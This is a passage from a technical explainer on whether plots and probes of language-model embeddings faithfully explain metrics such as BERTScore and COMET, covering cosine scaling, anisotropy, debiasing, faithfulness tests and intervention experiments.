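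The warnings can also be wrong. For "cell", the colours indicated a problem in UMAP's plot, but the plot had kept the senses apart, and the linguist traced the problem to the clustering program. The experts who tried LayerFlow found the quality measures the hardest part to interpret. Sevastjanova and colleagues used at most about 150 points per layer, which is enough for one word in many sentences but not for a large collection of translations.

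### What a chosen axis can miss

Researchers have also used the gender axis to change embeddings. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and others proposed removing gender bias from words such as "nurse" by subtracting the part of each vector that lies along a gender direction. Parallax uses the same calculation to take "lawsuit" out of "suit". After the subtraction in the 2016 method, every treated word is at zero on the gender axis, so a plot on that axis shows no bias.

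Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods of removing bias and found that they mostly hide it. The bias was much smaller by the methods' own definition, but the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected it, and Gonen and Goldberg could recover it from those distances.

The invented vectors show how this can happen. Removing the "he"–"she" direction turns "captain" and "nurse" into the same vector, (1/2, 1/2, 2/3). Now give every word a fourth number, which is 0 for both pronouns, 0.5 for "nurse" and "maid", and −0.5 for "captain" and "boss". Such a number could come from the other words that tend to appear around these jobs. Removing the pronoun direction does not change this number, so a neighbour list would still show "nurse" close to "maid" and far from "captain".

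A plot on chosen axes can show only differences along those axes. A word at zero may still carry the association, as the treated embeddings show, and a gap between two words does not prove that the axis matters. Suppose an analyst suspects that the translation with a score of 0.84 was too informal, and plots both translations on an axis from "informal" to "formal". They will almost certainly land in different places, because two different vectors rarely have the same position on any axis, so the gap is not evidence that the metric penalised informality. The analyst could repeat the plot with other pairs of words for formality, and with random pairs, to see whether the gap is unusually large. Even if it is, the result would describe the embeddings, and the metric might not use that direction.

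## Does nearness on a plot match what the metric measures?

Neighbour lists and plots on chosen axes use exact values from the original vectors, so they contain no projection error. They can still mislead if the metric uses different values. A plot usually shows straight-line distances, whereas BERTScore compares angles and COMET passes the vectors through a trained network. These mismatches would remain even if a flat plot preserved every distance.

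### Length and angle

On a plot of the vectors **a** = (1, 0), **b** = (10, 0) and **c** = (0.7, 0.7), **c** lies close to **a**, and **b** is far to the right. But **a** and **b** point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1.

| Pair | Straight-line distance | Cosine | Distance after scaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** and **b** | 9.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| **a** and **c** | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

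Dividing each vector by its length removes the conflict, as the last column shows. The squared distance between any two vectors is

$$\|\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\|^2=(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})\cdot(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})=\|\mathbf{a}\|^2+\|\mathbf{b}\|^2-2\,\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}$$

If both vectors have length 1, the first two terms add up to 2 and the dot product is the cosine, so the squared distance is 2 − 2cos. This is why distances and cosines agree after scaling, as Bouhsine shows in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026).

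Anyone plotting vectors to understand a cosine metric should therefore scale them to length 1 first. With PCA, the scaling should come before subtracting the average, because subtracting first would change the angles. Loganathan and colleagues used this order when they measured how many neighbours PCA loses. If a metric uses straight-line distances between unscaled vectors, the analyst should plot them unscaled.

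According to *Semantics at an Angle* (2025), the embedding services of OpenAI and Google return vectors already scaled to length 1, while many other providers and open models do not. BERTScore scales vectors inside its own program, so an analyst who takes vectors straight from the language model has to scale them too.

An experiment on contradictions and paradoxes shows how far length can dominate a plot. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model, 85 statements based on 17 philosophical cases. One statement described a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and its coherent counterpart described a square inside a circle. The model had to label each statement as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. Lee recorded the 2,560 numbers that the model produced at each layer just before it began to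 answer.

At layer 12, the main axis of the plot showed little except the lengths of the vectors, which do not affect a cosine metric. This axis, the first principal component, held 92.2 per cent of the variance, which would normally count as an excellent result, but positions along it had a correlation of 0.99995 with vector length. After Lee scaled every vector to length 1, the first component's share fell to 26.1 per cent.

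The plots also did not show a distinction that the vectors contained. The four labels did not form separate clusters at any of the four layers Lee plotted. Lee then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's vectors, to separate coherent statements from the rest. Lee kept all five versions of each case together in either the training set or the test set, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a reworded statement. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two groups, was 0.69 at layer 12 and reached 0.79 at layer 18. Guessing would give 0.50, and a classifier using only the token count reached 0.54.

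A distinction can lie along a direction with so little variance that PCA drops it. A trained metric could use that direction even if the plot didn't show it. Lee's evidence is limited to one model and 17 cases. Every coherent statement was also a specially written control, so the probe may have used some other difference between the controls and the other statements.

### Crowded vectors

Scaling makes distances agree with cosines, but the cosines are hard to interpret. If a model's vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two random words would have a cosine of about 0 on average. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured this average in BERT, GPT-2 and an older contextual model, ELMo. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. The vectors crowd into a narrow cone, which researchers call anisotropy.

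A cosine therefore needs a baseline. Ethayarajh's example is a word whose occurrences in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. The word's vector hardly changes with context if random words average 0, but if they average 0.99, its occurrences are less alike than random words are. Ethayarajh subtracts each layer's average for random words. An analyst could similarly mark where a random word would fall on a row of neighbours.

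Baselines also differ between models. Loganathan and colleagues found that the average cosine between a search query and its ten nearest documents was 0.84 for one model and 0.50 for another. They measured the two values on different collections and warn against comparing them directly.

A PCA plot can hide the crowding. The vectors (30, 1) and (30, −1) have a cosine of 899/901, or about 0.998. PCA subtracts their average, (30, 0), and puts them at opposite ends of the plot. Plotting software then stretches the axes to fill the page, so the two nearly parallel vectors appear far apart.

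### A few numbers can dominate the cosine

In that example, the first number in each vector accounts for almost the whole cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found the same imbalance in real models. They wrote the cosine as a sum over the positions in the vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

Each term is the contribution of one position. They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, deleted the positions that contributed most, and recalculated the cosines. The last two columns give the squared correlation between the old and new cosines. It is 1 if deleting the positions didn't change how the pairs compare with one another, and near 0 if those positions determined almost all the differences between pairs.

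| Vectors | Average cosine | Share from the top position | Agreement without the top position | Agreement without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| word2vec (static) | 0.130 | 3% | 0.998 | 0.993 |

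In layer 11 of BERT, one of the 768 dimensions largely determines which tokens count as similar. In GPT-2, the dimension that contributes most to the cosines affects their order less than the size of its contribution suggests. A dimension changes the order more when its value varies a lot between tokens. If the value is large but nearly the same for every token, it raises all the cosines by a similar amount and leaves their order mostly intact.

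These dominant numbers are a concern because the positions that dominated the cosine were not the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel found this by setting one position at a time to zero and measuring how much the predictions changed. The values in the dominant positions correlated strongly with punctuation and with a token's place in the text.

To fix this, they propose standardising each position by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. After standardisation, cosines agreed better with people's judgements of word similarity. But BERTScore does not standardise the vectors, so doing so before plotting may give a better picture of the model's embeddings and a less accurate one of what BERTScore compared.

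Word frequency also distorts the picture. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) reports that the top two principal components of BERT and XLNet vectors, which are the axes of a PCA plot, largely reflect how common a word is. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues) found that cosines between BERT vectors understate the similarity of frequent words, compared with human judgements. It names BERTScore among the metrics that use such cosines. BERTScore's optional weighting by rarity would reduce the effect on the score.

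### When is cosine good enough?

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) gives the most systematic answer so far. It compares 19 similarity measures on 19 models and seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs. Parupudi calls a model crowded if the most variable coordinate of its vectors accounts for more than 1 per cent of the total variance. In GPT-2 that coordinate accounted for 41 per cent, and the average cosine between two random sentences was 0.996.

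The best alternative to cosine raised the rank correlation with the labels by only 0.001 on the ten models with well-spread vectors, but by 0.055 on the nine crowded models. A measure that replaces the numbers in each vector with their ranks achieved nearly all of the 0.055 gain, because a giant number then counts only as the largest one, however large it is.

Parupudi also removed the ten directions with the most variance from each model's vectors. On the crowded models, cosine's correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the other measures' advantage over cosine shrank by 87 per cent. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10 per cent, which is good evidence that the dominant directions cause the problem. On the well-spread models, removing the top directions made cosine slightly worse, because those directions carry useful information there.

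Most of the models trained for sentence similarity produced well-spread vectors, so cosine suits them. The vectors from RoBERTa, which BERTScore uses for English, were crowded together, and the best alternative to cosine scored 0.057 higher on them. BERTScore might not improve by the same amount, because Parupudi compared one vector per sentence and BERTScore matches individual tokens.

### Can a cosine be arbitrary?

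Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise a more basic objection. They studied recommender systems that give each user and each item a vector and predict with the dot product of the two. If a user has the vector (3, 2) and two films have (1, 1) and (1, −1), the predictions are 5 and 1. Dividing the user's first number by 10 and multiplying each film's first number by 10 gives (0.3, 2) for the user and (10, 1) and (10, −1) for the films. The predictions are still 5 and 1, but the cosine between the films rises from 0 to 0.98.

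Both versions fit the data equally well, so the training does not determine the cosine. Steck and colleagues prove this for linear models with one common kind of penalty on large values. In an extreme case, a rescaling that leaves the fit unchanged gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. Another common penalty, applied separately to the users' and the items' vectors, prevents such rescaling, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines are the most useful ones. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems but do not prove it.

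Bouhsine replies that the training is at fault. If the training itself keeps every vector at length 1, as it does for many sentence-embedding models, the vectors can't be rescaled because that would change their lengths. Bouhsine overlooks an exception in the proof. Scaled to length 1, the two original films are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying their first numbers by 1.22 and their second numbers by 0.71 leaves both lengths at 1 but raises the cosine from 0 to 0.5. A third film at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, because its length would become 1.22. The exception therefore hardly matters for a large and varied collection.

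Bouhsine concedes that scaling the vectors after training does not remove the arbitrariness. BERTScore scales the vectors of BERT and RoBERTa after training, so this defence of cosine does not apply to it. The case for using cosine in BERTScore rests on how well the scores agree with human judges.

### What does a BERTScore of 0.74 mean?

In *Learning to Reason for Text Generation from Scientific Tables*, Moosavi, Rücklé and colleagues (2021) had language models describe tables from scientific articles. They distrusted BERTScore because it gave one nonsensical output a score of 0.74. In *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022) object that this score means little by itself, because a metric can have any range and BERTScore's is particularly narrow.

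With the large version of RoBERTa, scores often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, according to the developers' note *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*. To make them easier to read, Zhang and colleagues paired sentences from the web at random, a million pairs for each language and model, and took the average BERTScore as a baseline *b*. The rescaled score is

$$\hat{X}=\frac{X-b}{1-b}$$

An average random pair then scores 0, and a perfect match still scores 1. In the *bert-score 0.3.13* documentation's example, an F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. The table applies this baseline to the nonsensical description, the two translations that scored 0.91 and 0.84, and 50 descriptions that an expert wrote for Moosavi and colleagues without seeing the references.

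| Text | BERTScore | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical description | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| Two random sentences | 0.83 | 0 |
| Worse translation | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Better translation | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Expert's descriptions (average) | 0.99 | 0.94 |

On this scale, 0.74 is well below the score of two unrelated sentences. The gap between the translations covers about two fifths of the range from a random pair to a perfect match, and the worse translation scores barely higher than a random sentence. All this assumes that the scores came from the large RoBERTa model. Leiter and colleagues do not name the model behind the 0.74, and another model would have a different baseline.

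Rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking. In an example from Moosavi and colleagues, a correct description of a table scored 0.86, while a false one, which reported large improvements as losses, scored 0.87. Table captions, submitted in place of descriptions, averaged 0.84. BART, the best of their models, also averaged 0.84 with each of three amounts of training data. When people checked BART's statements for a sample of 58 tables, about 10, 40 and 20 per cent were correct for the three amounts respectively.

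Sentence vectors have the same weakness. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their cosine is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026) tested four current embedding models on 1.6 million scientific papers, grouped by citations into research communities. Of a paper's ten nearest neighbours, 45 to 52 per cent belonged to the same broad community but only 15 to 21 per cent to the same narrow one. A plot could therefore place a false sentence next to the reference and still represent the embeddings accurately.

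### Equal distances, different COMET scores

For BERTScore, a correct display of the cosines at least contains the quantities that produce the score. COMET's trained network breaks this link. Suppose the reference is (1, 1) and two candidates are (1.2, 1) and (1, 1.2). Both lie 0.2 from the reference, and their cosines with it are equal too. Now suppose that training has produced this simple scoring rule, where *c* is the candidate and *r* the reference:

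$$\text{score}=0.95-0.55\,|c_1-r_1|-0.2\,|c_2-r_2|$$

The first candidate scores 0.84 and the second 0.91. A third candidate at (1, 1.4) is twice as far from the reference as the first, yet it scores higher, at 0.87. COMET's real network is far more complicated, but it can also weight positions differently. Only the ranking version scores by distance alone.

In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed how much COMET's scores depend on its training data. They trained COMET several times, each time leaving out the best-rated or worst-rated quarter of the translations for one language pair, and scored the same test translations with each version.

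| Ratings left out of training | English–German score | English–Chinese score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| Lowest quarter, English–German | 0.790 | 0.770 |
| Highest quarter, English–German | 0.765 | 0.764 |
| Lowest quarter, English–Chinese | 0.783 | 0.789 |
| Highest quarter, English–Chinese | 0.772 | 0.751 |

Leaving low ratings for Chinese out of the training data raised the scores for German as well, although the German training data had not changed. Training also adjusts the language model inside COMET, so the experiment can't separate the effect of different vectors from that of a different scoring function. Scores also depend on the software version. The same model gave the same English–Chinese translations an average of 0.911 with an outdated version of the COMET package and 0.862 with the current one. An analyst who finds a gap between 0.91 and 0.84 should check that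 both scores came from the same setup before looking for a cause in the texts.

Some of COMET's scores barely reflect whether a translation is usable. When Zouhar and colleagues submitted Russian translations instead of Ukrainian ones, the average score fell only from 0.832 to 0.807. Fluent but unrelated Ukrainian sentences scored 0.472. Empty translations averaged between 0.335 and 0.392 in the four main language directions, and for 6 of 2,075 English–Chinese passages the empty translation scored higher than a real system's. Every empty translation should score 0 under the guidelines for human raters, but COMET's scores for them varied from passage to passage. Zouhar and colleagues think COMET's training examples probably included no empty translations.

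## When does a picture of a model's vectors explain what the model does?

A plot gives a fairly accurate picture of a metric's embeddings if it uses the same layer and scaling as the metric and keeps most of the neighbours. It shows the inputs to the metric's calculation but not the calculation itself, so explaining a score of 0.84 also requires knowing how the metric used the differences visible in the plot.

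### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* (Leiter et al., 2024) sorts explanation methods by whether they explain one output or a model's general behaviour. A plot of thousands of tokens is better suited to a question about general behaviour, such as "Does the metric penalise informal language?", than to one about a single output, such as "Why did this translation score 0.84?", because it doesn't single out any one decision. The question about 0.84 also implies a comparison with a higher score, such as 0.91, so a useful answer identifies a change to the translation that would have raised its score.

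Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Leiter and colleagues illustrate the difference with a metric that gives a score of 0.8 to "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert", a faulty German translation of "Things became complicated". One explanation for the score is that "bekamen" should be "wurden", but the meaning is easy to guess. Another is that "Die Dinge" has eight letters. The first is far more plausible, but the metric might really be counting letters, so the wording alone doesn't show which explanation is faithful.

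An experiment could show whether the score depends on the number of letters or on the verb. If the metric counts letters, replacing "Die Dinge" with "Die Sachen", which means much the same and has nine letters, should raise the score to 0.9, and correcting the verb should not change it. If the score depends on the verb, correcting the verb should raise it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise a correct explanation on sight would already understand the model. They don't accept usefulness as evidence either. They imagine a program that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help people judge the model's answers, although they have nothing to do with how the model works. Similarly, an embedding plot whose clusters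 match the topics a linguist expects is more plausible but not more faithful.

They also expect that no explanation will be completely faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must be wrong for some inputs. They suggest asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and kinds of input.

### Three tests for a picture

The methods that Jacovi and Goldberg review can be turned into three tests for a plot or any other picture of a model's vectors:

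- A reader who sees only the text and the picture can predict the model's output.
- Changing what the picture shows changes the output.
- The picture still passes when the texts are of a new kind.

The prediction test is based on forward simulation, in which people see an input and its explanation and predict the model's output. The PCA plot of "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" fails the test because a reader would predict a BERTScore of 1.00, when the actual score is 0.90. A row of exact cosines passes because the reader can take the highest value, as the metric does.

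The idea of changing something comes from erasure, in which researchers delete the words that an explanation marks as important and check whether the decision changes. For a plot, they would change the vectors instead. The requirement about new texts is there because explanations simplify, and it matters especially for PCA, whose directions depend on the texts the analyst put in.

Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a rule that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same decisions. Cosine plots can break this rule. Steck and colleagues rescaled the vectors of a recommender system in a way that changed the cosines but none of the predictions, so the two versions would produce different plots. The rule assumes that identical outputs come from identical reasoning, but two programs can sort the same list by different methods. Breaking the rule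 therefore suggests that a method is unfaithful but doesn't prove it.

### Simplified models on familiar and new data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) forced a model to compute with only the information that a low-dimensional picture retains, and compared its predictions with those of the full model. A reader usually can't make this comparison from the plot alone, because there is no way to run it and get predictions.

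Their main example was a small transformer (the type of network behind BERT and GPT) with two layers and vectors of 32 numbers. They trained it on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The task was to predict a closing bracket at least 10 positions after its opening partner. In "([])", for example, the last bracket has to be round because the first one is.

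A transformer finds a bracket's partner using attention, which computes a query vector **q** for the current position and a key vector **k** for each position up to it. The higher the dot product of query and key, the more information flows from that position. Friedman and colleagues plotted these vectors and coloured them by nesting depth. A vector's direction showed the bracket's depth, and another component showed whether the depth was odd or even. This resembled an algorithm that other researchers had written by hand, in which the first layer computes the depth and the second finds the most recent unmatched bracket at that depth. Many researchers would have presented the plot as an explanation without investigating further.

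To test it, they used singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to find the main directions of the keys and queries. Let the columns of *V* be the directions they kept. The simplified model replaces each dot product as follows:

$$\mathbf{q}_i^{\top}\mathbf{k}_j\quad\longrightarrow\quad \mathbf{q}_i^{\top}VV^{\top}\mathbf{k}_j$$

Everything else in the model stays the same. A second version replaces each key and query with the centre of its nearest cluster.

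With only four directions, the simplified model matched nearly 100 per cent of the original's predictions on familiar bracket patterns, even when the types of bracket were new. On unfamiliar patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75 per cent of the time. A version with eight directions made mistakes similar to the original's at shallow depths but did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The simplified models had kept the coarse distinction between odd and even depths but lost some of the finer information about depth. Simplifying by clustering produced the same kind of gap.

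Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. In another simplified version, each position took information only from the position with the highest dot product. This version matched the original except on deep nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so someone studying it would have overestimated the original's accuracy there.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger models that predict the next character in computer code. They trained the models on Java functions and tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. Each model had 16 attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention mechanism, and the researchers simplified one head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals better on Java than on the other languages, and the gap was widest for names that had already appeared in the function. When the researchers kept only 16 of one head's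 64 dimensions, the simplified model agreed with the original on 75 per cent of characters in Java and 61 per cent in the other languages, counting only characters that the original had predicted correctly. This head seems to find the earlier occurrence of a name and help copy what came next.

The researchers found no gap for Java functions with deeper nesting, or in a test where the models had to use a familiar verb in new combinations. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which a model can often guess from the surrounding characters. All these models were small, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to BERT or COMET. But the experiments show that a picture can predict a model's behaviour almost perfectly on one kind of text and much less well on another. An analyst who checks a plot of COMET's vectors against news translations would need to check it again for poetry or contracts.

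### Features with little variance

Part of the reason may be that PCA keeps what varies most, and a model can rely on something that varies little. For example, a model might receive two numbers, the first either 10 or −10 and the second either 1 or −1, and report the sign of each. If all four combinations are equally common, the first number accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99 per cent. A one-dimensional PCA plot would keep that 99 per cent but leave out the second number, so anyone using the plot would have to guess the second sign.

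Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found the same imbalance in trained networks. They gave a four-layer network 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and trained it to report two features:

$$f_{\text{easy}}=A,\qquad f_{\text{hard}}=(W+X+Y+Z)\bmod 2$$

The easy feature equals one input. The hard feature is 1 if the sum of four other inputs is odd. The remaining inputs are noise. The network learned to compute both features perfectly on new data, and each feature had its own output, so neither mattered more to the task.

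On a PCA plot of the layer just before the output, the points formed two clusters that depended entirely on the easy feature. The researchers then removed all but the top few principal components and ran the rest of the network. With two components, the network still output the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was no better than chance until they kept at least four. Someone who saw only the two-dimensional plot would have concluded that the network only copied one input.

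Lampinen and colleagues traced the imbalance partly to the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's share of the variance kept growing while the network learned the hard one. The gap narrowed but did not close when the network was trained on the hard feature first. Adding more easy features pushed the hard feature into later and later principal components. t-SNE did somewhat better than PCA with one easy feature, but with enough easy features it too showed clear clusters for them and made the hard one difficult to find.

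They also confirmed that the network used both features. Shifting the vectors along one feature's directions could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every input, without changing any answer about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift because it accounted for less of the variance.

Lee's study of contradictions and paradoxes had already found a distinction that a probe could detect but a PCA plot did not show. The experiment by Lampinen and colleagues goes further because it shows that the network uses the information missing from the plot. In a translation metric, the topic of a sentence could plausibly be the easy feature and a misplaced negation the hard one, though nobody has shown this for COMET.

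### Patterns that change with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a different kind of picture, a list of example sentences. To find out what a "neuron" (one position in BERT's vectors) stands for, researchers often run the model on a collection of texts, list the sentences with the highest values at that position, and look for something they have in common.

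Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron can seem to encode a single, simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. The same happens with directions in the embedding space, which correspond to weighted sums of several neurons. A shared theme in the sentences that activate a neuron or direction most strongly is therefore weak evidence of what it encodes.

They attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a small part of the sentences possible in English. A theme that the top sentences share in one dataset may therefore be missing in another. The same problem could affect the lists of words at the ends of a chosen axis. An axis whose ends look like "formal" and "informal" in a corpus of emails may look like something else in a corpus of novels, so the analyst should check it in more than one corpus.

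### Separation at the wrong layer

An analyst who wants to show that a model distinguishes true from false statements has to decide which layer to plot. One option is to calculate how well the two groups separate at each layer and plot the best one. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tried this with three open language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The four datasets paired a true and a false answer to the same prompt, or used true and false claims. After each layer, Aiersilan recorded the vector of the answer's last token and calculated

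$$\text{separation ratio}=\frac{\text{distance between the averages of the two groups}}{\text{average spread within the groups}}$$

In 6 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the ratio was highest at block 0, before the first transformer layer. At that point a token's vector doesn't yet depend on the rest of the sentence. "Paris" has the same vector whether the question was about France or Spain, so the vector can't reflect whether the answer is right. Aiersilan attributes these peaks to the identity of the tokens, and the points for true and false answers overlapped heavily on the plots of block 0. (Elsewhere the paper describes the ratio as rising through the early layers in every combination, which doesn't fit these six.)

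Aiersilan also trained a linear probe at each layer to tell true answers from false ones, and reports the results as AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true answer a higher value than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best layers scored between 0.904 and 1.000 and were mostly around the middle of the network or later. For Llama 3.1 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, the probe did best at the layer with the highest separation ratio, where both PCA and t-SNE showed distinct groups.

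The plots at the best layers show a real difference between the vectors. But the datasets supplied all the answers, so the colours mark whether a text is true, not what the model did with it. Aiersilan trained and tested each probe on the same dataset and did not change any vectors to see whether the models' outputs would change.

### Information that a model does not use

A probe can succeed by using information that doesn't affect the model's output. Suppose a model's vectors are (*a*, *b*), where *b* is 1 for formal texts and −1 for informal ones, and the output is 3*a*. A probe can predict formality perfectly from *b*. Setting *b* to 0 would stop the probe from working but wouldn't change any of the model's outputs.

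The type of probe also matters. *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out that a linear probe recovers only what the vectors encode linearly, whereas a probe with several layers can calculate the answer itself. This is a minor concern in Aiersilan's study, where the larger probes scored at most 0.01 higher than the linear ones. But even a linear probe shows only that the information is available in the vectors.

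Activity is no better a guide to use. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, measured how much each unit in a layer contributes to the layer's output. A unit multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector, and the layer adds up the results. If **u** is one unit's contribution and **m** is the total, the unit's share is

$$\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{m}}{\|\mathbf{m}\|^2}$$

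Suppose one unit has an activation of 8 and the output vector (0, 0.375), and another has an activation of 1 and the output vector (4, 0). They contribute (0, 3) and (4, 0), which add up to (4, 3). The first unit accounts for 9/25, or 36 per cent, of the total's squared length, and the second accounts for 64 per cent. A plot of activations would make the first unit look more important, although the second contributes more. These shares describe the output of one layer, and later layers may not use what a unit contributes.

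### Changing a direction and measuring the output

Researchers therefore test use by intervening. They stop the model partway through its calculation, change a vector **x**, let the remaining layers run and compare the outputs. One option is to delete a direction with the subtraction that Parallax uses to take "lawsuit" out of "suit". For a direction **v** of length 1, two others are

$$\text{shift: }\ \mathbf{x}+\alpha\mathbf{v}\qquad \text{swap: }\ \mathbf{x}+\big((\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x})\cdot\mathbf{v}\big)\,\mathbf{v}$$

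Shifting adds a chosen amount α. Swapping copies in the value from another input, whose vector is **x**′.

The analyst in the earlier example suspected that a translation had scored 0.84 because it was too informal, but did not test this. With COMET, the analyst could do so by shifting the translation's vectors towards "formal" and recomputing the score. If the score rises, and equally large shifts in random directions don't raise it, the metric responds to that direction. If the score doesn't change, the axis describes the embeddings but does not explain the score.

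Interventions can mislead too. Aleksandar Makelov and others argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a swap can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose the first number in a vector is 1 for one kind of input and −1 for the other, but the later layers ignore it. The second number strongly affects the output but is always 0, and the model tells the two kinds of input apart elsewhere. Replacing the value of (−1, 0) along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) with that of (1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second number is no longer 0, so the output changes, although the model never uses this diagonal direction on ordinary inputs.

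Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues observed in practice to the way the experiments trained and evaluated the directions. Either way, an analyst can guard against the problem in the example by checking that the changed vectors resemble those the model produces on real texts.

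### Plots of true and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) plotted vectors first and then carried out the interventions. They gave LLaMA-2, a family of language models from Meta, simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and made PCA plots of the vectors at the full stop. True and false statements separated clearly in the plots for the versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters.

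They had good reasons for plotting this vector. In a preliminary experiment, they replaced the vectors for a false statement about Chicago, one position and layer at a time, with those for a true statement about Toronto. Swaps at the end of the statement in certain layers strongly affected whether the model labelled the statement true or false. Their datasets also varied little in topic or sentence structure, so the top principal components were more likely to reflect truth. When they plotted the vectors at the last word instead of the full stop, the plots sometimes grouped statements by that word, such as all those ending in "China".

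The plots also showed where the pattern failed. In the smallest model, number comparisons clustered by features such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction.

To get a direction for the intervention, Marks and Tegmark subtracted the average vector of the false statements from that of the true ones. They compared this with the direction from logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, which can tilt away from the feature of interest to avoid interference from another. They took directions from one set of statements and tested them on another, claims about what Spanish words mean. They added the direction to the vectors of false claims, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured *D*,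 the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false claims, the effect is

$$\text{effect}=\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}}$$

If *D* is normally −0.8 for false claims and 0.8 for true ones, and the shift raises *D* for false claims to 0.4, the effect is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. An effect of 0 means the model's answers didn't change, and 1 means it called false claims true as confidently as it normally does true ones. For true claims, the effect is the drop in *D* divided by the same 1.6.

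| Statements that supplied the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
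| Likely and unlikely text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction from statements about cities changed the model's answers about Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that the model uses the direction and that it applies to a new kind of input. The table also shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model uses its direction. The probes trained on true and false statements were about equally accurate on the Spanish claims, but in the 13-billion-parameter model the two directions from the city statements had effects of 0.13 and 0.77.

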